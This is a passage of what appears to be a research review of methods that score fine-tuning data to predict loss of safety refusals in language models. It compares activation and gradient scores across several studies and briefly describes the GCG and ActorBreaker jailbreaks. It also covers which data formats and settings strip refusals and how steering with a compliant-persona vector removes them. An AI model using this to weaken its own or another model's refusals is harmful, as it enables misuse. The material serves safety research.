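This is much like the projection difference, but with the rejected response in place of the model's own. For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS, the gradient method that He and colleagues also built on, to preference training. They gave it the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful accepted response and a harmless rejected one. For a third ranking, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one.

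Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the activation score ranked highest, about 8% of the dataset, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, more than the gradient method or GPT-5-mini achieved. But at the smallest deletion, 3,000 pairs, both of those methods did better than the activation score. The best method may therefore depend on how much data a developer is willing to lose.

Other changes to the data worked better than deleting flagged pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss of accuracy on GSM8K. The responses in the dataset came from 20 language models. A variant of the activation score identified the four worst models, and deleting every pair that involved them reduced harmful answers by 84%.

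In the top-ranked flagged pairs, a user asks for something crude, explicit or insulting, the accepted response provides it, and the rejected response declines. Preference training on such pairs directly rewards the model for complying. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that the score would find harmless-looking recipes or lists in Alpaca that weaken refusals. The test also covers only one narrow weakness in one model.

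Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) tries to forecast the effects of preference data before a model is trained on it. It passes the data through the model and measures which internal concepts distinguish accepted responses from rejected ones. Goodfire reports that these forecasts explained 90% of the variation in what the models learned (an R² of 0.9). Preference training on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially ones presented as fiction. Changing the data or the training restored the refusals without losing the gains in general performance.

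The same data had almost no effect on sycophancy overall, although models started to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. A sycophancy score could have been accurate for the overall trait without predicting the refusal loss. The project doesn't compare its forecasts with those of a gradient method. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the technique into a product.

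### Deleting a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest removal test. They trained four models on SafeTulu, a version of Tulu 3 without the fifth of the data that their gradient score ranked highest. They compared these with models trained on all of Tulu 3 and on versions with a fifth of the data removed at random, by a language-model judge, or by the two-anchor score.

They tested the models with two attacks designed to get around refusals. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker spreads the request over a conversation that begins with innocent questions about related people and objects. Both attacks used harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and HarmBench's classifier labeled the answers. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for GCG and then ActorBreaker,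 averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random | Judge | Two-anchor | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 / 43.0% | 52.0 / 41.7% | 47.3 / 39.7% | 46.3 / 42.0% | 37.0 / 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 / 42.7% | 40.0 / 43.3% | 39.0 / 41.7% | 35.3 / 43.3% | 30.3 / 39.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 / 47.0% | 48.0 / 46.0% | 46.3 / 45.7% | 49.0 / 46.7% | 41.3 / 43.3% |
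| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 / 41.7% | 9.7 / 43.7% | 8.7 / 43.3% | 9.3 / 41.3% | 7.0 / 37.7% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in all eight comparisons. Reddy and colleagues report an improvement on GCG of "up to 22%", which is a relative reduction. For Qwen, the ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 40% in relative terms but by only 4.7 points, because the model was already much harder to attack with GCG. Against ActorBreaker, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by three to seven points.

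The models didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything. On ORBench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that only sound dangerous, SafeTulu changed the refusal rate by less than four points in either direction. Scores for mathematics, coding and medical knowledge also stayed close to those of models trained on all of Tulu 3.

We can't calculate what share of the refusal loss SafeTulu prevented, although we could for Zhang and colleagues' test, because Reddy and colleagues don't report the ASR of the models before fine-tuning. Tulu 3 also isn't purely benign data, because it includes two collections of safety training examples, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, in which many prompts are harmful requests.

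The filter deleted about 40% of both collections, twice the average rate for the dataset. One deleted example refused a request about illegal pornography in one line. The filter has no safe anchor, so a refusal can score high because it shares a subject with the harmful answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR on GCG fell from 38.0% to 33.7% when the filter deleted 10% of the data and to 30.3% at 20%, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. Losing refusals may be one reason why deleting 40% of the data was worse than deleting less.

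SafeTulu's advantage over the judge is less impressive than it looks. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, with ties broken at random. Filtering by these ratings removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every mathematics, code and science collection. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but we would expect such uniform rates if almost all of these examples tied with a score of 0.

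On that assumption, the judge scored only about 5% of Tulu 3 above 0, and nearly three-quarters of its deletions were random. The results for smaller deletions fit this explanation. When the judge deleted only 10% of the data, Llama's ASR fell to 35.0%, close to the gradient filter's 33.7%. When it deleted 20%, the ASR was 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filtering.

The two-anchor score did little better than random deletion on OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. SafeTulu's score did better without a safe anchor, which is surprising given He and colleagues' results. But the two scores differ in several other ways, and we can't tell which differences mattered without testing them separately.

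Reddy and colleagues found that the filter disproportionately deleted simple requests to write a Python function and mathematics solutions that included a failed attempt to run Python code. They suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but they haven't tested this by deleting only those examples and retraining.

### Scores that need the damaged model

In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients could link insecure code to the harmful answers that models give after training on it. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They scored each example by its average gradient similarity to harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to non-programming questions. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure code using this score.

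| Model | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The score of 0.865 comes from a model that training on insecure code had already made misaligned. With the original Mistral model, the same method did slightly worse than chance, so it would have rated the secure code as more dangerous. With the original Qwen model, it did only slightly better than chance. Gradients helped diagnose the cause of the misalignment after training, but they would not have predicted it.

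Several of the other methods also need a model that training has already made less safe. Goodfire's first score uses harmful answers from the checkpoint after preference training, and Kowal and colleagues' gradient methods use answers from the fine-tuned model. Paulo and colleagues also compute their gradients at the end of training. A developer can use these methods to repair a dataset after a bad training run, but not to predict the safety loss before the first run.

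SafeTulu passes this test because Reddy and colleagues computed its scores before training any of the four models on Tulu 3. Vector Filter, the projection difference and the compliance-shift score also need only the original model. The contrast between SafeTulu and the insecure-code experiment suggests that gradients can predict some kinds of harm before training but not others. Emergent misalignment may be harder to predict because the harmful answers have little to do with code.

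### What the scores cost

Activation scores were 7 to 21 times faster to compute than gradient scores in the three studies that timed both. Each comparison below is within a single study because the studies used different models and hardware.

| Study | Data scored | Activation score | Gradient score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | Vector Filter: 57 seconds | Influence functions: 1,161 seconds | 20× |
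| Kowal and colleagues | 1,000 examples | Projection difference: 142 seconds | Influence functions: 1,161 seconds | 8× |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 examples | LARF: 10 minutes | Two-anchor: 3.5 hours | 21× |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 examples | Compliance-shift: 30 minutes | Two-anchor: 3.5 hours | 7× |
| Goodfire | 378,000 pairs | Activation score: 12 GPU-hours | LESS: 128 GPU-hours | 11× |

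These times leave out some of the preparation, including the curvature estimate for influence functions. Goodfire's figure is for an activation score that already exists. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests from two checkpoints, with and without formatting instructions, and had GPT-5-mini grade all 3.2 million answers. The grading would have cost about $2,000 at the price per answer they paid to grade the training data.

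The activation and gradient methods used the same prompts, so this cost affects only their comparison with the GPT-5-mini ranking, which cost $500 and didn't need the prompts. The search may also have been larger than necessary, since the score used fewer than 2% of the requests. Scoring the training data cost only about $30 with activations and $320 with gradients. For a company that can afford to train the model, the $290 difference matters much less than which method prevents more harm.

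Speed matters more when a developer wants to score many millions of examples. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 with gradients in less GPU time than Goodfire needed to score 378,000 pairs with activations, but they used a much smaller model. A projection score would also be faster in a smaller model, so this comparison doesn't show that gradient scores now take less compute than activation scores.

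### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Kowal and colleagues measured evil and sycophancy, while Goodfire and Reddy and colleagues measured how often models gave harmful answers. The evidence can therefore favor gradients for finding data that makes a model evil and activations for finding data that makes it compliant.

The data matters at least as much. Activations represent what a text is about and how it is written, so they should work well when the damaging examples are openly hostile or harmful, as many were in Goodfire's preference data. A judge that reads the examples can also do very well in such cases. Gradients beat content classifiers when all the advice was bad, and in Tulu 3, where little of the data is overtly harmful. But how overtly harmful the data is can't explain every result, because Zhang and colleagues found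 that projection beat gradients on harmless examples from Alpaca and Dolly.

The studies also compared their methods with baselines of very different strength. Projection beat the two-anchor score in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and SafeTulu's gradient score beat it in Reddy and colleagues' tests, but nobody has compared projection with SafeTulu's score directly. SafeTulu's other main baseline was a judge whose deletions were probably mostly random, while the judge in Rosser and Lee's test found 97% of the flawed data and beat every other method.

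No published study appears to have compared projection onto an evil or sycophancy vector with gradient similarity as predictors of refusal loss from harmless data. Tulu 3 would be a good dataset for this comparison, once its harmful requests and refusals were excluded. Researchers could make five versions of it, each with the same number of examples deleted, choosing the examples by SafeTulu's score, the compliance-shift score, projection onto an evil vector, projection onto a sycophancy vector, or at random. They would then train the same model on each version and measure its refusals and traits before and after training.

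## Control experiments: random data, gradient size and response format

Filtering with a score makes sense only if some examples do much more damage than others and a simpler property, such as length, wouldn't pick out the same ones. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on gradient scores. The experiments below all measure loss of refusal, so they don't show whether the same controls matter for evil or sycophancy.

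### Training on the least dangerous examples

Guo and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep a model safe by training only on examples whose gradients conflict little with safety. They ranked the Alpaca examples in two ways. The first follows He and colleagues and measures the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the gradient of openly harmful examples. The second uses the method of *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which selects outliers in harmless data.

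They took the 100 examples with the least conflict from each ranking and trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. They did the same with two versions of the model that they had first trained to refuse harmful requests more often. The table gives ASR on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, by similarity to harmful gradients | Least conflict, by the outlier method |
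|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Before this training, the rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for the other two. Choosing examples by similarity to harmful gradients therefore prevented about a third of the rise in the first two rows and 14% in the last. The outlier method prevented less of it, and in the last row its examples did more damage than random ones. Differences of a few points mean little, because separate runs on 100 Alpaca examples in the same paper differ by up to four points.

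Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. The table supports this, but it is a weak test of the two-anchor score. They describe ranking examples by similarity to a harmful reference gradient and mention no safe anchor, and this version had already failed on Alpaca in He and colleagues' tests. A two-anchor ranking might have found safer examples. Guo and colleagues also write that the most conflicting examples did comparable damage, but they give no figures, so we can't tell how much the damage differed between the two ends of the ranking.

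### Why random data did so much more damage than in 2024

He et al. measured an ASR of 13% after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, compared with 76% for Llama-3.1 here. The training method can't explain the difference, because both groups trained all the weights for five passes in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps.

The two groups used different harmful requests and different judges, which can change the ASR a lot. The original Llama-3.1 model had an ASR of 6.2% on HEx-PHI but about 55% on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. Still, fine-tuning raised the ASR substantially on both. On StrongReject, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the ASR of the model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples from about 10% to 53%.

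The amount of safety training before fine-tuning also affects how often a model gives harmful answers afterward. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama-2-7B model with no safety training to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca and measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI, with a moderation model as judge. The rate of harmful answers was 56% when the safety training used 1,000 random examples, 41% with 5,000, and 32% with all 7,774. The choice of safety examples had a smaller effect. The rate was three to five percentage points higher when they resembled the later fine-tuning data than when they didn't.

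None of the Llama-3.1 versions came close to 13%, though. The 10,000 extra safety examples lowered the ASR after random data only from 76% to 63%, and a version aligned with DPO had an ASR of 67%.

The learning rate is a more likely cause. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that larger learning rates generally harmed safety more, and Guo and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 random Dolly examples at a lower rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. The ASRs on AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as judge, were 9.8% and 12.7%. Guo and colleagues got 66.9% and 73.6% with just 100 Dolly examples.

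The starting models were the same, so their original safety training can't explain this difference. The learning rate could explain it, but so could the harmful requests and judges, which also differed. Bach and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiments but don't specify the fine-tuning method for this one.

Guo and colleagues used harsh training settings. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Such a model would be of little use to developers even if it reliably refused harmful requests. Their finding that even carefully chosen examples greatly damage safety may apply mainly to training that also damages the model's general abilities.

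An experiment by Springer and colleagues also suggests that the choice of examples matters more under some conditions than others. They compared 100 random Alpaca examples with the 100 that He and colleagues had selected using Llama-2. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and training method | Before training | Random examples | Selected examples |
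|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | 1.11 | 1.76 | 3.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | 1.24 | 2.92 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | 1.24 | 2.68 | 3.15 |

In full fine-tuning, random data caused a quarter as much safety loss as selected data in Llama, but more than two-thirds as much in Qwen. The Qwen runs used twice the learning rate, so the difference may reflect the settings as well as the model. With LoRA, neither dataset caused much safety loss in Llama, so scoring the data could hardly have helped.

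### Changing the optimizer instead of the data

Guo and colleagues cite *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) for the view that aggressive optimizer settings contribute heavily to the loss of safety. They also tested a change of optimizer themselves, replacing ordinary training with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which steers the weights toward regions where small changes don't raise the training loss much.

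On 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM lowered the ASR from 63.6% to 32.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 75.4% to 63.3% for Llama-3.1. The Qwen improvement is larger than any that Guo and colleagues got by choosing examples for Llama. But the protection largely disappeared at 5,000 examples, where Qwen's ASR was 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% with ordinary training, and Llama's was 68.5% with ASAM and 71.2% with ordinary training.

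A forecast made without accounting for the optimizer can therefore be wrong by 30 percentage points even if its ranking of the examples is perfect. This error matters less to a developer who only wants to know which examples to delete, as long as the ranking stays the same when the settings change. Testing whether it does would require training on the same high- and low-ranked sets at several learning rates.

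### How training can turn toward danger

Springer and colleagues' theory offers one reason why examples with harmless-looking gradients might still weaken refusals. Let *g*(θ) be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and θ* the starting weights. The Fisher information matrix *F* measures how strongly a small change of the weights in each direction alters the model's probabilities on safe behavior. Its *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the safety-sensitive subspace, and *P* projects onto that subspace. The theory assumes three conditions:

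- Low-rank sensitivity: safety depends strongly on these *d* directions and very little on the rest. In symbols, λ<sub>d</sub> ≥ λ and Σ<sub>j>d</sub> λ<sub>j</sub> ≤ ε, where λ<sub>j</sub> is the *j*th largest eigenvalue and ε is small.
- Initial orthogonality: the first gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, ‖*P g*(θ*)‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: as training proceeds, the gradient turns toward the sensitive subspace at some minimum rate γ, ‖*F*<sup>1/2</sup> *P* ∇*g*(θ*) *g*(θ*)‖ ≥ γ.

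In the last condition, ∇*g* is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and multiplying it by *g* shows how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. If all three conditions hold, then after a short training time *t*

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{1}}\,t - O(t^3)$$

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose safety depends only on *b*, and the fine-tuning loss is −*a* − *ab*. At *a* = *b* = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so it has no component along *b*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves *a* to 0.1 and leaves *b* at 0. The slope with respect to *b* is −*a*, which is now −0.1, so the next three steps move *b* to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06.

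A gradient score computed at the start would rate this training as perfectly safe. Projection scores also use only the original model, and they contain no term for how the gradient will turn. Measuring the turn for each example separately wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The training gradient is an average over *n* examples, so the turning term is a sum over pairs:

$$\nabla g\; g = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} H_i\, g_j$$

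Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient of example *j*, and *H<sub>i</sub>* is the Hessian of the loss on example *i*. An example's contribution depends on the rest of the dataset, so a fixed score for each example can't fully measure it.

We can't tell from the theory how often this matters in practice. Springer and colleagues checked only low-rank sensitivity, using the model's gradients on 100 safe answers. They consider curvature coupling to require too much computation. But the condition needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector. Standard methods can compute this product without building the full matrix, using a few times as much computation as a gradient, so an approximate test should be possible.

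They also propose an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along sensitive directions. It requires the fine-tuned weights, so developers can't use it to predict harm before training. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it didn't clearly separate the examples selected from Alpaca, the harmless-looking data for which a predictor is most needed. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness.

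The *t*⁴ growth in damage that they derive from this result is less secure than the drift itself, because their proof leaves an error term proportional to *t*³. For small *t*, the only case the proof covers, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted damage.

### Gradient size instead of direction

The two-anchor score scales every gradient to length 1, so it ignores gradient size. Bach and colleagues tested size alone by ranking Dolly examples by ‖∇ℓ(*z*; θ*)‖, with no harmful or safe anchors. They trained on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, on 3,000 random examples, or on the 3,000 closest to the median gradient size. The table gives ASR on AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

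| Model | Before training | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Avoiding large gradients prevented most of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) that random data caused. In longer experiments, models were trained with LoRA on four datasets in turn, using only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest to the median size. ASR averaged over the four stages was 10.2% for Qwen2.5 and 18.3% for Llama-3.1, compared with about 31% and 32% when a random 20% was used. Choosing the smallest gradients lowered ASR further, to 8.4% and 13.3%, but the models did slightly worse on the tasks they were learning.

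The examples with large gradients mostly have short answers. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues found that responses averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. Many of the short ones answer classification questions. A chat model assigns more probability to longer replies, so a one-word answer has a high loss and produces a large gradient. Gradient size may therefore be little more than a compute-intensive measure of how short and unexpected an answer is.

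Other experiments gave conflicting results for short answers. In the SQSD tests, training on the shortest Dolly answers produced a very low ASR, perhaps because they contained too little text to teach the model much. A score based mainly on gradient size never ranked all five groups correctly. The judge, Llama Guard, might also have inflated Bach and colleagues' figures, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it labels many single-letter replies unsafe. But the SQSD tests also used Llama Guard, so this can't fully explain the difference.

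If large gradients are the problem, limiting their size during training should help as much as removing the examples. Bach and colleagues tried this with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length. For Qwen2.5, clipping lowered the average ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that the examples matter for more than the size of the training steps they cause. The test is not decisive, because clipping normally acts on the average gradient of a batch, and one unusual example can still determine that average's direction. They also used a version of Adam, which largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size.

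Bach and colleagues also found that, in the last layer, larger gradients had a slightly higher cosine similarity with the direction from the aligned model's weights back to the pretrained model's weights. They take this as preliminary evidence that examples with larger gradients undo safety training. But a training step moves against the gradient, so by their definition, a positive cosine means that the step moves away from the pretrained weights. The result on gradient size doesn't depend on their explanation.

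### Lists and the first few tokens

He et al. noticed that many of the most damaging examples were lists. Hsiung et al. tested whether format alone could identify damaging data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters using Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, chose a cluster of requests for lists, and trained the model on 100 random examples from it. They report that this caused 15.7% more harm than training on the 100 examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of harmful data, and that a cluster from Dolly caused 16.3% more harm than the corresponding Dolly selection.

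A developer could therefore find very damaging data without any harmful anchors, at least judging by this comparison with an activation score. Hsiung and colleagues didn't compare their clusters with examples chosen by gradients. They argue that the damage comes from training on very similar examples, but they chose the Alpaca cluster because it contained lists, which they already knew could be damaging. To separate the effect of similarity from the effect of format, they would need to train on equally tight clusters of, say, translations or poems.

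The Dolly cluster includes requests to sort musicians into DJs and singers, or comic-book characters into Marvel and DC. These are classification questions like those in Bach and colleagues' high-gradient group. The answers also start without an introduction.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests why response format might matter. It found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers and makes the model very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" When the training data lacks such openings, the first tokens produce large gradients. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the resulting changes also affect the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions.

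The timing fits this explanation, since most of the increase in attack success rate (ASR) came in the first ten steps. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries raised its ASR on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as judge, from 1.5% to 13.6% in ten steps. After more than 600 steps, the rate was 14.9%. When the training data was dialogue summaries, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end.

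Qi and colleagues then changed the training loss to penalize changes in the model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. This reduced the ASR after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. A weak penalty on every token worked nearly as well, giving 3.9%, so this result is little evidence that the first tokens are responsible. The strong early penalty mattered much more for data designed to undo safety training. After training on openly harmful examples, for instance, the ASR was 86.2% with the weak penalty and 4.6% with the strong early one.

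The penalized runs also raised the learning rate gradually over their first ten steps. Qi and colleagues found that this warm-up helped, though they attribute most of the improvement to the new loss. So for harmless data, it may be enough to slow changes early in training, wherever in the response they occur.

If unfamiliar openings cause the safety loss, He and colleagues' gradient score may work partly by detecting them, since it uses only the first 10 tokens of each response. A more direct test would keep the content of the damaging examples but add the model's usual introduction to each answer. If the ASR then stayed low, the format would be the cause.

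### Controls on projection scores

Zhang and colleagues compared the compliance-shift score with random data, and the choice of examples made a very large difference. Training Llama-3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores gave an ASR below 1% on DirectHarm4, whereas the examples ranked safest in Guo and colleagues' experiment gave an ASR above 50% for the same model and dataset. But the two experiments used different numbers of examples, different scores and different tests. To test whether projection identifies safe data better, researchers would need to train on the 100 examples with the lowest projections, using Guo and colleagues' settings.

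LARF has been tested with more controls than the compliance-shift score, including deleting examples at random, testing examples from the middle of its ranking, and separately ranking examples by length. But its lowest-ranked Dolly responses were also very short, so comparing high- and low-scoring responses of the same length would show how much the direction adds beyond length.

No study appears to have tested whether a projection ranking still predicts refusal loss when the learning rate or optimizer changes, or when the same answers are rewritten in another format. Evil and sycophancy vectors would first need to be compared with gradient scores on harmless data, and that comparison is also missing. The format test would be especially useful for the compliance direction. This direction comes from comparing harmful answers with refusals, and the two usually open very differently, so it could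 partly represent how an answer begins.

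## Measurements of what fine-tuning changes inside the model

Researchers who use projection scores to predict refusal loss assume that a model's activations shift along the score's direction when it loses its refusals, an assumption they can check directly. If training on harmless data weakens refusals without moving the model toward evil or sycophancy, projecting the data onto the evil and sycophancy vectors should predict refusal loss poorly, or only through a correlated feature such as response length.

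### A shift toward compliance

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's activations before and after benign fine-tuning along their compliance direction and a second direction they call harmfulness perception. The second direction is the mean activation at the last prompt token for 100 harmless prompts minus the mean for 100 harmful ones, so a higher value means that a prompt's activation is more like those of harmless prompts. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in the model's middle layers, so a model could become more compliant without getting worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

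Zhang and colleagues found that, on the harmful requests in DirectHarm4, fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers, but from a middle layer onward the activations moved a long way along the compliance direction. Harmfulness perception rose only slightly, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters after fine-tuning. They conclude that the fine-tuned model can still tell the two apart and answers harmful requests because it has become more compliant.

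The evidence is only correlational. It comes from one model, whose shift along an evil, sycophancy or random direction was not measured, so the shift may not be specific to the compliance direction. A better test would be to check whether models that shift further also show a larger drop in refusals. The versions of Llama-3-8B in the ranking tests would be suitable, since their attack success rates on DirectHarm4 ranged from 1.25% to 91%.

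A model may no longer use the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts even if their activations still form separate clusters. After harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues' classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its original cut-off often no longer separated them because the activations had shifted. A model's later layers could fail on shifted activations in the same way.

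### A refusal signal that compliance overtakes

Guo and colleagues looked at how the choice between refusing and complying develops from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens those layers favor. For a harmful prompt *x*, let *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*)<sub>t</sub> be the score that layer ℓ gives to token *t* as the first token of the answer. With a set *R* of tokens that open refusals and a set *C* that open compliant answers, the margin is

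$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

The margin is the refusal score minus the compliance score, so a positive margin favors refusal. In a model trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive and the refusal signal no longer determined the answer.

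Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin, and copying the fine-tuned model's activation into the original model turned the margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

This experiment is an intervention, but it doesn't support that conclusion. After the final layer, the model only normalizes the activation and converts it into token scores. Copying the activation at that point therefore copies almost all of what determines the output, including the effects of every earlier layer. The result would be close to 100% even if all the damage had occurred in layer 10.

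Separate evidence about the last layers comes from the sharpness of the refusal loss (how strongly a small weight change can affect it). In one weight matrix of the final layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold after training on the 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for the loss on answers to science questions. This shows where refusals became most sensitive to further weight changes, which may not be where training weakened them.

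The recovery experiments are better evidence that some of the model's safety training survives fine-tuning. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, just 10 safety examples brought the ASR on HEx-PHI back to 0%. Even after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR without further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256.

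A refusal naturally follows an apology in almost any model, so some improvement was likely. But the phrase worked much better in the model with more safety training, which suggests that part of that training remained. Adding the phrase to harmless requests would be a useful control. If the model refused those too, the phrase would have restored refusal but not the ability to refuse only harmful requests.

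Harmful data may damage the model differently from harmless data. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples and tracked a few directions that represent refusal. As the ASR rose, activations on harmful prompts moved away from these directions, and the directions themselves rotated. Their measurements differ too much from Guo and colleagues' for a direct comparison. But if harmless training overrides the refusal signal and harmful training damages it, the similarity of harmless examples to harmful ones would imperfectly predict their effect.

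### Steering toward a persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona can cause refusal loss by steering models without fine-tuning them. They extracted a compliant-persona vector from the contrast between instructions to be compliant and opposite instructions, and added it to the activations at layer 20. In some runs, they also removed the activations' component along that vector at a single layer. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that the models refused.

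| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
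| Added, then random component removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Steering nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, and removing the persona component at layer 20 restored them to 96.8%. Zhong and Li compare this with 1.6% after removing a random direction, but they removed the random direction at layer 22, where removing the persona component restored refusals to 85.9%.

The 96.8% is also less informative than it looks, because removing the component at layer 20 cancels the steering before any later layer can use it. Removal at layer 18 couldn't have worked, since the steering came afterward. The result at layer 22 is stronger evidence, because removing the component there still brought back most refusals after two more layers had processed the steered activations.

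Steering that removed refusals didn't always produce harmful help. Of Llama's steered outputs, 56.2% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise neither a clear refusal nor a real answer, and only 42.2% were classified as getting past the refusal. Steering this strong may push the model into states that ordinary fine-tuning never produces.

The compliant-persona vector is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would give −1. The vector still reduces refusals, which is unsurprising because the questions used to extract the persona included requests for information with no warnings or caveats. Zhong and Li also extracted an evil vector, but measured its effect on hostility, emotional attunement and coherence, not on refusals.

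Tang and colleagues steered with sycophancy and hallucination vectors during fine-tuning, but they also did not use an evil vector. Steering with the hallucination vector reduced the HarmBench attack success rate in Qwen2.5-14B from 91.2% to 6.3%, and it also greatly reduced attack success in their two smaller models.

The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction differed between benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model less sycophantic but raised the ASR on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same model's compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR on HarmBench stayed at 48%, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes in Llama could be noise.

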